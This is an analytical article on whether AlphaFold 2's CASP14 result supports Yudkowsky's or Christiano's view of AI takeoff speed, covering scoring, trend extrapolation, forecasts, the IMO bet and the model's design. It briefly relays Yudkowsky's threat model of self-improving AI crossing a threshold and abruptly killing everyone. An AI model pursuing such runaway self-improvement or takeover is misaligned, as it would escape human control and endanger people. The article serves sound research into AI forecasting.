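# AlphaFold 2 as evidence in the Christiano–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff

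## What was the takeoff debate about, and why did a protein contest enter it?

AlphaFold 2 is a machine-learning system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, entered it in 2020 in CASP14, the fourteenth round of a blind test that structural biologists hold every two years, and won by a very wide margin. A year later the result came up in an argument about how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition that people who study the risks of advanced AI call takeoff. Its speed matters for anyone trying to prepare, because governments and laboratories might get almost no warning of a fast takeoff, whereas in a slow one weaker AI would already have changed the world a great deal before very powerful AI arrived.

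The debate was between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Christiano is a gradualist. He expects that when people work hard to improve a measure, it will rise without large jumps. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

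### Christiano's thesis and Yudkowsky's objection

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, February 2018) made the gradualist case that Yudkowsky attacked. It argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI before anybody builds the real one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would bring. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes Christiano's figures, in which "merely very powerful" AI might bring growth of 50% a year, incredibly powerful AI would bring 100%, and the gap between the two would probably be a matter of years.

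To make the claim testable, Christiano tied it to world output, the total value of what the world's economies produce. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which the essay uses as the ordinary rate, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff is much faster than ordinary growth. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists Christiano's test alongside the categories of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries and "moderate" for those that last months or years. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate in Bostrom's terms.

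Yudkowsky replied on 14 September 2021, first in running comments on the essay and then in a typed conversation with Christiano. MIRI published the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), late that November. Yudkowsky readily predicted that the four-year doubling would never happen. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

His central objection concerns precursors, meaning earlier systems that contain much of a later system's technology. He did not doubt that they would exist, or that people would find them easily enough in hindsight. What he rejected was the inference from a large share of the technology to a large share of the effect. A precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the later system's ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was his example: it added only a small amount of new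 technology to what AI researchers already had, and yet, he said, it broke the trend in Go performance. (Christiano thought that Yudkowsky was greatly overrating the trend break in DeepMind's board-game programs.)

Yudkowsky also argued that an AI's effect on the world need not grow smoothly with its ability. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if nearly all of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. And when a process feeds on itself, a tiny difference can completely change the outcome. If each fission in a nuclear pile causes 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out; at 1.001, it keeps growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves its own design may cross a similar threshold, in which case a system just below it would give little hint of what the next one could do.

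Human evolution was the historical case that mattered most to Yudkowsky. He reckoned that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano had replied in the essay that natural selection did not favour usefulness in chimpanzees, so the leap came in a measure that nothing was optimising, whereas AI developers will optimise for usefulness directly and investors will pay them to do it. He wrote that anyone able to raise a given sum for an AI that could take over the world could almost certainly have justified half that sum six months earlier for one that merely transformed it, and would have collected the profits in between. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point because, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case proves that small design changes can bring very broad gains in ability, and AI researchers might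 stumble on such a change too.

Late in the conversation, Christiano narrowed his claim. He said he had no strong view on whether a precursor would contain 90% of the technology, but he thought earlier systems could do "practically the same thing" as the decisive system, only less well. In his view, if one AI can improve itself explosively in a day, another could have done it in a month, years earlier. This is a better claim to test than the one about technology, because it can be checked wherever people have measured successive systems on one task. Those measurements might help settle the disagreement between the two men, which counting shared components can't do.

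Protein structure prediction has such a record. Christiano's essay had asked believers in fast takeoff for historical examples of a missing ingredient that made a large difference. Yudkowsky listed AlphaFold 2 because DeepMind had combined components with scattered precedents into a system that performed far better than specialists expected, even after AlphaFold 1 had surprised them two years earlier.

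### How the contest works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Much of the protein's function depends on that shape. Experiments by Christian Anfinsen in 1961 showed that the sequence of amino acids encodes the shape, with some important exceptions. Predicting a structure from a sequence means using the order of the amino acids to compute where the atoms end up in space. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) cites an estimate that a chain of 100 residues would need about 10<sup>52</sup> years to find its fold by trying shapes at random. Real proteins mostly fold in milliseconds to seconds. A program can output the correct shape without explaining how the protein reaches it. The paper compares a good predictor to a powerful new laboratory technique for determining structures.

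CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run since 1994. It tests predictions against structures measured with the older techniques, which are X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) and cryo-electron microscopy. Laboratories that have just solved a structure, or are about to, give the organisers the sequence and hold back the structure. The organisers post the sequence, and entrants normally have three weeks to return their models, or 72 hours if the entrant is an automatic server. Independent assessors then compare the models with the measured structures as these become available. The rules in CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2020) bar assessors from competing in the parts they judge and forbid entrants to approach them directly with queries.

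Machine-learning results most often mislead because the answers were in the training data. This arrangement prevents that, since the structures had not been released. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, count 97 research groups from 19 countries at CASP14. The groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions across all categories. For single-protein structures, the assessors divided the targets into 96 units and scored each separately.

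Some targets are much harder than others because known protein structures offer less help with them. If a target resembles a protein whose structure biologists already know, a program can use that structure as a template and adjust it. CASP sorts its targets into four classes by how much of this help is available. The hardest class, free modelling, consists of targets with no detectable relationship to any known structure, and so no usable template. Entrants may still use the sequences of related proteins, which laboratories have determined in enormous numbers, and AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on them. For most of CASP's history, accuracy was much lower on the difficult targets, so gradualists and their critics both have reason to look at results there.

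The main score is GDT_TS, short for Global Distance Test, Total Score. Software lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds what percentage of the residues lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre; neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein sit about one and a half apart.) The score is the average of the four percentages, as CASP's *Results Table HELP* sets out:

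GDT_TS = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4

If a model of a hypothetical 200-residue protein places 100 residues within 1 ångström, 140 within 2, 170 within 4 and 190 within 8, the percentages are 50, 70, 85 and 95, and the score is their average, 75. The counts are cumulative, so a residue within 1 ångström gets credit at all four distances, and one that is 3 ångströms out gets half credit. A residue more than 8 ångströms out gets no credit, however far out it is, so a model can get one loop of the chain badly wrong and still score well.

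Experts differ somewhat on how to read the scale. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that a model scoring above 50 usually has the overall fold of the protein's backbone right, and that one scoring above about 90 is competitive with experiment, because measured structures also contain errors and a perfect 100 is highly unlikely. Bouatta and colleagues set stricter thresholds of 70 for a correct overall shape and more than 95 for experimental accuracy. AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4, so whether it "matched experiment" depends a little on which threshold one uses.

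### Jumps, surprises and effects

Whether a large gain in points counts as a jump depends on how fast the score was already rising. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts worked out a way to size jumps that accounts for this. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and gives its size as the number of years by which the progress came early. In their example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

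AI Impacts' researchers call a discontinuity moderate at 10 to 100 years of progress and large at 100 or more, and they ignore anything below 10. They also label it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation. That label is a matter of judgement, as is much of the procedure. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier data points, and the researchers then decide by eye which stretch of the past counts as the trend and whether it is linear or exponential. That choice can change the result considerably. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was a discontinuity of around 400 years in ship size on a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years on a hyperbolic trend, which fits the record of naval ships better.

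The definition sets a fairly high bar for CASP results. Rounds are two years apart, so a result has to equal at least twelve years of earlier progress, or six rounds' worth at once, to reach even the moderate class. The AI Impacts investigation has no entry for AlphaFold 2; its last large revision came a month before CASP14 released its first targets. It did examine two well-known cases in AI, AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and found that none reached ten years.

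When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over whether AlphaFold 2 was sudden, they treated three questions as one: whether the score jumped, whether the result surprised people, and whether the effect on the world jumped. The historical cases in Grace (2020) show how easily the answers can differ.

The first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, in August 1957, produced a discontinuity of about 500 years in the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Grace argues that an observer could plausibly have forecast it. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a missile that coasts most of the way must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the record was bound to jump once rockets had the range. By contrast, in 1986 physicists found a ceramic that lost all electrical resistance at around 30 kelvin, which astonished them for theoretical reasons and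 won a Nobel Prize, though the temperature was not radically above the trend. A large discontinuity can also have little practical value. The *Great Eastern* was a huge jump in ship size, but it was worth very little to shippers, never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years.

Surprise is the weakest evidence of the three because it depends on what people had forecast. Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of reader persuaded by Christiano's essay "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". Christiano replied that anyone who says this should have made his own predictions beforehand, and he offered to bet. A jump in the score is easier to establish, given an agreed trend, and it bears on the gradualist expectation that measures people compete hard to improve will rise steadily. But Christiano's test for slow takeoff is based on world output, not benchmarks, and Yudkowsky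 himself held that neither version of AlphaFold had yet had much impact on the real world.

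## Did AlphaFold 2 break the trend, and did it surprise forecasters?

AlphaFold 2 scored far above anything in CASP's history, but how many years of progress the result equals depends on which stretch of that history one treats as normal. The most useful record is a bar chart in DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company's announcement of the result. It gives the best team's median GDT_TS on free-modelling targets, the ones with no known structure to copy from, in every round since CASP7 in 2006. (Teams may submit five models for each target, and the chart counts the best of the five.) The last three rounds matter most for sizing the jump:

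| Round | Winner | Median free-modelling GDT_TS | Gain per year since the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | an academic team | about 40 | |
| CASP13 (2018) | AlphaFold 1 | about 59 | 9.5 |
| CASP14 (2020) | AlphaFold 2 | 87.0 | 14 |

The two older scores are approximate. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) puts them at around 40 and under 60, and Our World in Data (2022) extracted its data for the series from a printed chart with a digitising tool.

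Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed against DeepMind in 2018, described the longer record in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a blog post from just after that round. The best scores on free-modelling targets had been roughly flat for about ten years before CASP10 in 2012. They began to rise at CASP11 and rose substantially at CASP12, once programs could use the fact that residues that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. He estimated that AlphaFold 1's advance was about 1.8 times the average advance per round between CASP10 and CASP12. Dividing AlphaFold 1's 19 points by 1.8 gives an earlier pace of 10.6 points a round, or about 5.3 a year. This figure is rough because AlQuraishi used means and DeepMind's chart has medians.

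### The CASP14 result

AlphaFold 2's median score across all targets was 92.4. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the best model from any group scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the 96 targets. In the free-modelling class, the best model scored above 90 on about 30% of targets and 80 or more on 75%. These figures mostly reflect AlphaFold 2's performance, since another group beat it on only four targets.

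AlphaFold 2's few failures were mostly unusual cases. AlQuraishi counted only 5 of its 93 predictions scoring below 70 in a second blog post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. Three of those proteins were parts of larger complexes, and AlphaFold 2 predicts chains one at a time. Laboratories had measured the other two with NMR. For one of these, the organisers found that the best models fitted the raw NMR data better than the official structure did.

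*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's paper on the system, reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 for the next best method, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5. (DeepMind's announcement gave a backbone error of about 1.6, which counts every residue.) The official ranking adds up how many standard deviations each entry scored above the average entry, and *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* lists the totals as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up. These totals can't be used to compare rounds because they depend on who else entered.

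On the free-modelling targets, the next best predictions scored around 62, about 25 points behind AlphaFold 2. That is almost exactly on the old trend, since adding 5.3 points a year to the 2016 score of 40 gives 61 in 2020. AlQuraishi had found much the same in 2018, when Yang Zhang's second-placed team improved by almost exactly the normal amount for one round. So the rest of the field stayed roughly on its trend while DeepMind pulled away. The 2020 runner-up might have scored lower, though, without DeepMind's 2018 talks, which gave other groups enough detail to reproduce AlphaFold 1's results right away.

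### How many years ahead of the trend?

AI Impacts' measure of a discontinuity, the number of years by which progress came early, works out here as

years ahead = (gain in points ÷ earlier points per year) − years elapsed

Between 2018 and 2020 the gain was 28 points in two years.

| Earlier trend | Points per year | Years of progress in the gain | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 1's step, 2016 to 2018 | 9.5 | 2.9 | about 1 |
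| Academic progress, 2012 to 2016 | 5.3 | 5.3 | about 3 |
| A nearly flat record, say 1 point a year | 1 | 28 | 26 |

AI Impacts counts a jump as even a moderate discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlphaFold 2 would meet that threshold only if the earlier trend were below about 2.3 points a year.

A gradualist would probably defend using AlphaFold 1's pace as the baseline, because by 2018 everyone knew that the field had a faster competitor, and a sensible forecast for CASP14 would have started from that competitor's record. Christiano's view allows for this. He told Yudkowsky that giant wins can come from a new competitor with a faster rate of progress, and that when a large laboratory takes over a record from an individual programmer "the jump is still more like a few years" (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He was talking about AlphaGo, but the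 description fits CASP quite well.

Yudkowsky would have good reason to object, since this baseline counts the first half of DeepMind's advance as part of the trend. If the aim is to find out how much warning the record gave before DeepMind arrived, the gain should be measured from 2016, which makes it 47 points in four years. At 5.3 points a year, that equals 8.9 years of progress, so AlphaFold 2 was about five years early.

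He could also argue that the revival between 2012 and 2016 was too short to count as a trend. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* puts the best overall median at 47 in 1994 and around 60 in 2002, after which it stagnated. If it was still about 60 in 2016, it had risen by 0.6 points a year over those 22 years, and AlphaFold 2's overall median of 92.4 came about 50 years early. But that series mixes easy targets with hard ones, and a forecaster who used it in 2016 would have ignored the recent gains on the hard ones. The best-supported estimate from the free-modelling record is that AlphaFold 2 came three to five years early, mainly because the runners-up stayed on the trend used for that estimate for two more rounds.

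Even so, that answer is based on little data. The estimate of the academic pace comes from two rounds of progress, and AlQuraishi told readers to take it "with a mountainful of salt". The estimate of AlphaFold 1's pace comes from a single step, from one team's score to another's. The free-modelling class at CASP14 had only 23 targets, and their difficulty changes from round to round. AlQuraishi worried that 2020 might have been an easy year, but the organisers measured the difficulty and found the targets harder than in the previous few rounds, so the raw scores, if anything, understate the gain.

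A bigger problem is that scores can't exceed 100. A perfect score in 2020 would have been 41 points above AlphaFold 1's, which is less than six years ahead of the trend of 5.3 points a year. No system could have produced a ten-year discontinuity on this baseline, so not finding one isn't evidence of smooth progress. The real ceiling is also lower than 100. Kryshtafovych and colleagues took about 90 as the likely limit, based on earlier rounds. They also note that the hardest targets tend to have the least accurate experimental structures, so some of AlphaFold 2's remaining shortfall may be due to experimental error.

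One way to allow for a ceiling is to track the points still missing from a perfect score. This shortfall fell from 60 in 2016 to 41 in 2018 and 13 in 2020, a cut of about a third followed by one of about two-thirds. If the shortfall normally shrinks by a constant fraction each year, AlphaFold 2 was four years ahead of AlphaFold 1's pace instead of one. For the academic pace, extending the trend of 5.3 points a year back from 2016 gives a shortfall of about 71 in 2014. Against that pace, AlphaFold 2 was about 12 years ahead, just enough for a moderate discontinuity. A defensible change of scale is therefore enough to move the result across AI Impacts' threshold.

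The scores support Yudkowsky more clearly on a narrower point. He mocked the expectation that somebody else would have "a precursor 90% as good as AlphaFold 2" before DeepMind built it. He attributed this view to Robin Hanson, an economist who had argued against him about takeoff in 2008. Measured from random predictions, which score around 20, AlphaFold 1's gain on the hardest targets was about 58% of AlphaFold 2's, and the 2020 runner-up's was about 63%.

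### What people had expected

AlQuraishi provides the best evidence on whether AlphaFold 2 surprised forecasters, because he published an extrapolation two years beforehand. In his 2018 post, he calculated that if the trend, adjusted for AlphaFold 1, continued, the mean score would reach about 85 in two more rounds. That would solve the problem by 2022 for the overall shape of the chain. He added that there was no real reason to believe the trend would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs, and that people might have left the conference too optimistic because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

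When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he assumed a median score of around 80, which would have meant four years' expected progress in two. A few days later he learned that the median was 92.4. He wrote that he had never in his life expected "to see a scientific advance so rapid". When some people on Twitter credited him with predicting it, he corrected them. In 2018 he had expected a median backbone error of 4 ångströms by 2022, but the field reached 1.6 in 2020. He had not expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s, although he never published that forecast.

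How much AlphaFold 2 surprised him therefore depends on the measure. The overall shapes came about two years ahead of his trend line, and the fine details perhaps eight years ahead of his private guess. He compared the result to having 2020's image-recognition accuracy in 2012, which also suggests a lead of about eight years. Simply extrapolating the score would have given him a more accurate forecast than his doubts about it did.

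Other specialists were just as startled. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a review by CASP14 participants, describes an online meeting in August 2020, when the assessors knew DeepMind's entry only as group 427. One of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had "cheated somehow". Another assessor, Andrei Lupas, was able to test this with a membrane protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to work out for nearly a decade. AlphaFold 2's model let the laboratory solve it. Nobody had known the structure beforehand, so the group could not have obtained it by cheating.

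AlQuraishi first estimated that academics were ten years behind DeepMind, while a friend said two, and he then wondered whether he was being harsh. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, written after DeepMind published its methods in July 2021, he settled on at least five or six years. This is close to an estimate based on the scores, since closing a gap of 25 points at 5.3 points a year takes nearly five years. His figure is one person's judgement, but he had studied the design closely and had built a rival system.

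None of this shows that gradualists in particular were surprised, which Yudkowsky's "flatfooted" charge requires. Structural biologists were not forecasting from a theory of takeoff. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions, offers a loose test, because its forecasts tend to resemble Christiano's views. From early 2019 its forecasters gave more than an 80% chance to a breakthrough in protein structure prediction before 2031. They were probably surprised that it came so early. If they had thought it equally likely in each year, an 80% chance before 2031 would have implied a little under a 25% chance by the end of 2020.

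AlphaFold 2 also technically did not meet the question's strict criteria. The question was still open, at 99%, when it appeared beside Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021). The later forecast erred in the other direction. The community gave Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, a 90% chance of winning CASP15 in 2022, but the question resolved no.

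Yudkowsky made the same charge about AlphaGo and GPT-3, for which there is even less forecasting evidence. Before AlphaGo became widely known, Metaculus forecasters gave an AI about a 30% chance of beating a top human Go player in 2016, but DeepMind's chief executive had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened. Metaculus had no question that closely matched GPT-3.

Christiano had replied that such a charge needs predictions made in advance, and he thought predictions based on Yudkowsky's views would have been much more wrong than right for 2015 to 2020. Yudkowsky did not answer with an earlier forecast of AlphaFold 2. He had conceded a mistake, saying that those years had gone further in his direction, away from Hanson's, than he had expected. This counts against Hanson's position more than Yudkowsky's, but it also means Yudkowsky's theory had not let him predict how fast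 things would go.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their forecasts differed, and in November 2021 they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that such an AI would solve the hardest problem.

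He thought an AI was more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, because four or five solved problems can be enough for gold and the problems might happen to suit a machine in one of the four years. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

Yudkowsky did better on the gold medal. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. The model worked under the students' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A prediction market on the question resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

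Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had (16% against 8%), which earned him what Christiano called one bit of credit. By the simplest calculation, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Without a gold medal, the same calculation would have favored Christiano by a factor of only 1.1 (92% against 84%). Christiano later agreed that doubling Yudkowsky's relative weight was generally unreasonable, since neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

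The result on the hardest problem matched Christiano's forecast. In 2025 that was problem 6, in combinatorics, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models each solved the other five problems but not that one. A year earlier, a DeepMind system had solved problem 6 and earned a silver-medal score. But that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's rule problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the system failed it. Yudkowsky had given no number of his own for the hardest problem, so the two men can't be scored against each other on it.

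Christiano had also said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and sociological facts limit progress more than the steady scaling of machine learning does. But he did not think it would be much evidence about trend extrapolation, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, or about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

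## Did AlphaFold 2 come from new ideas, accumulated ones or more investment?

Protein structure prediction, unlike theorem proving, had attracted competing research groups for more than two decades. In Christiano's view, that should have made a large jump less likely, unless less effort was going into the field than it seemed. Yudkowsky attributed the jump to DeepMind's unique ability to combine many scattered ideas into one very complicated system. Both explanations depend on how DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 and on what its rivals lacked.

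### From related sequences to distances

Most modern methods for predicting a protein's shape start with the sequences of related proteins. Many species have versions of the same protein, with different sequences but much the same shape. A program collects these sequences from public databases and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain.

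Suppose that residues 30 and 90 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes residue 30 bulkier, the protein may fold badly unless residue 90 becomes smaller. Organisms with a compatible pair survive more often, so over time the two residues come to vary together. Biologists call this coevolution, and a program can use it to infer that the residues are neighbours in the folded protein even though they are 60 places apart on the chain.

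The signal is noisy because if residue 30 touches 90 and 90 touches 140, columns 30 and 140 may also vary together even if those two residues don't touch. Detecting it also requires enough related sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond about 100 adds little.

*Before and after AlphaFold2* describes how AlphaFold 1 used this signal in two stages. First, a neural network of a type common in image recognition took features of the alignment and predicted the probabilities of different distances between each pair of residues. It also predicted the angles along the backbone. A separate procedure then combined these predictions into a score for any candidate structure, and adjusted the structure in small steps until the score stopped improving.

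The network in this design learned to predict distances rather than structures, a weakness because errors in the second stage could not be used to correct the first. AlQuraishi writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that most of the field also worked with tables of distances, and he thought the step from the table to a three-dimensional chain "left much to be desired". AlphaFold 1 still won the hardest class in 2018 by 52.8 to 36.6 on CASP's summed standard scores. Its general approach resembled its rivals', so good execution probably explains the win better than a new idea does.

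### One network, trained end to end

DeepMind completely redesigned the system for 2020. AlphaFold 2 outputs the atoms' coordinates directly. DeepMind trained it end to end, so errors in the final structure led to adjustments in every part of the network, including the part that processes the alignment.

That part is the Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks that work on two tables. One holds the alignment, and the other stores information about how each pair of residues is related in space. Each block uses each table to update the other, whereas an earlier design had passed information only once, from the alignment to the pairs.

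The blocks also update the pairs in triangles. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A can't be more than 10 from C. DeepMind arranged the connections so that the entries for A–B and B–C feed into the entry for A–C, and left the network to learn the relationship from data instead of imposing the rule. AlQuraishi's group had tried to enforce such rules mathematically, and he came to see DeepMind's approach as a general lesson in how to use expert knowledge in machine learning.

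The structure module comes next. It treats each residue's backbone as a small rigid body that can move and turn independently, and it starts with all of them at the same point. For the moment it ignores the fact that the residues form a chain. This lets it correct every region at once, without having to swing half the protein around to fix one joint. In training, the main measure of error compares the predicted and true structures from the position of each residue in turn:

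error = average over all atoms i and residues k of min(c, |x<sub>ik</sub> − y<sub>ik</sub>|)

Here x<sub>ik</sub> is the predicted position of atom i in residue k's frame of reference, y<sub>ik</sub> is its measured position in the same frame, and c is a cap that stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the result.

The network then takes its own output as input and repeats the whole process three more times, which DeepMind calls recycling. To track its progress, the researchers extracted a structure after every block in all four passes, for a total of 192 structures. The network found the final shape of one CASP14 protein, LmrP, within the first few blocks, but it kept rearranging the parts of ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, almost to the end.

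Training data was scarce, because laboratories had determined structures for only about 100,000 unique proteins, while billions of sequences were known. DeepMind trained one network on the measured structures, used it to predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences, and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from measured structures. To stop the new network from just reproducing the first one's predictions, the researchers gave it cropped proteins and thinned-out alignments. They also hid parts of the alignments and trained the network to fill them in, a technique they took from language models.

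### Which components mattered?

Jumper and colleagues tested the design with ablations, in which they removed a component, retrained the system and measured how much accuracy it lost. They measured accuracy on 87 protein units from CASP14 and on 2,261 other chains for which known structures offered little help. They concluded that a variety of mechanisms contributed. Recycling improved accuracy markedly for little extra training time, and training on the system's own predictions also helped considerably. Networks with only one of the two kinds of triangle update were still highly accurate, but those with both were better.

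Other parts added very little accuracy. A final clean-up step based on physics removes unrealistic bonds but doesn't raise the GDT score. At CASP14, DeepMind ran the main part of the network several times on different samples of the alignment. It later found that dropping the repeated runs made predictions eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

The ablation that most impressed AlQuraishi removed invariant point attention, the component that the structure module uses to process positions in space. Performance barely changed as long as recycling stayed on. He had expected explicit three-dimensional computation to matter more, and inferred that the Evoformer had already worked out most of the structure.

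This result also shows why the losses from separate ablations are hard to add up, since components can substitute for one another. The clearest numbers come from a related test in which DeepMind removed sequence databases instead of parts of the network. Removing one large database lowered the mean score by 0.4 points, and removing another lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, more than five times the sum of the separate losses. Most proteins' scores barely changed, but a few fell by over 20 points. A small loss from removing one component therefore doesn't prove it was unimportant, and nobody can divide AlphaFold 2's lead neatly among its parts.

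Still, the evidence is clearly against a single decisive trick, which fits Yudkowsky's description of "many secret sauces all combined in one place". Many of the ingredients had precedents. Attention, the mechanism at the centre of the Evoformer, came from language processing, and recycling resembles methods in computer vision. Facebook researchers developed a similar network for alignments at about the same time. The structures and most of the sequences came from public databases that biologists had spent decades building. DeepMind's collaborators made one large sequence database, but they released it, and several other CASP teams used it.

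But AlQuraishi thought AlphaFold 2 was much more than an assembly of known parts. He counted the equivalent of six or seven solid machine-learning papers in it, with many conceptual innovations that had nothing to do with computing power or engineering. If he is right, Yudkowsky gave DeepMind too little credit for invention. That would hardly weaken Yudkowsky's argument, though, because a cluster of new ideas is even harder to foresee than a new combination of old ones.

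### Was the field neglected?

In general, Christiano explains jumps in progress by the level of investment. When few people have worked on a problem, a well-funded newcomer can make large gains cheaply. As the problem becomes valuable, more people work on it and use up the easy improvements, so progress becomes smoother. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he did not apply this explanation to protein folding, and said he had no idea how many people were working on it.

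He did apply it in detail to Go. On 21 September 2021, a week after the first conversation, he told Yudkowsky that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. (A stone is a unit of playing strength, which DeepMind equated with 230 points of Elo, a rating based on game results.) The first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier, so it was close to the trend. AlphaGo's successor, which Christiano called AlphaZero, was about eight stones better than that, and he first estimated that it came five or six years ahead of the trend.

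He then redid the calculation in Elo. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, and the earlier pace was about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress, in about 5 years, so 11 years early

Christiano subtracted at least two years for the extra computing power that AlphaZero used while playing, and a little more because games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in strength. That left seven to nine years, but in a later note he settled on about ten, "which I agree is just a lot bigger than 5". This was also much more than the "few years" he had suggested the week before, and just large enough to count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

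Christiano attributed the jump to the move from individual programmers to a large laboratory, since people had invested extremely little in playing better Go. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who shares much of Christiano's view of takeoff, agreed with him about the earlier trend and said that DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go software. Shulman had used the same analysis to bet successfully on AlphaGo before its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

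Protein structure prediction looks much less neglected than Go. The 97 groups at CASP14 included specialists who had worked on the problem for decades. DeepMind's advantage was that it had more people working on a single system. Its AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, all but one of them at DeepMind, while an academic group would typically have had only a few people to put on one system. The field's researchers were divided among many competing projects, which made it difficult to build a design in which every part affects every other.

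Computing power explains less. Training took 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips about eleven days, or roughly 34,000 core-hours, which a well-funded university group could probably have obtained. DeepMind also had to train an earlier model to produce the extra examples, and it entered five models in the contest. The experiments that led to the final design probably used far more computing than any of these runs, and a company with its own chips had a larger advantage there.

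Whether Christiano's explanation works for AlphaFold 2 depends on what counts as investment. If it means the total effort in the field, protein prediction was already fairly crowded, and the jump is hard for him to explain. If it means the largest coordinated effort, DeepMind's entry changed the field much as it had changed Go, which fits his explanation better. The risk is choosing the definition after seeing the result, because almost any breakthrough comes from a project that looks uncrowded if it is defined narrowly enough.

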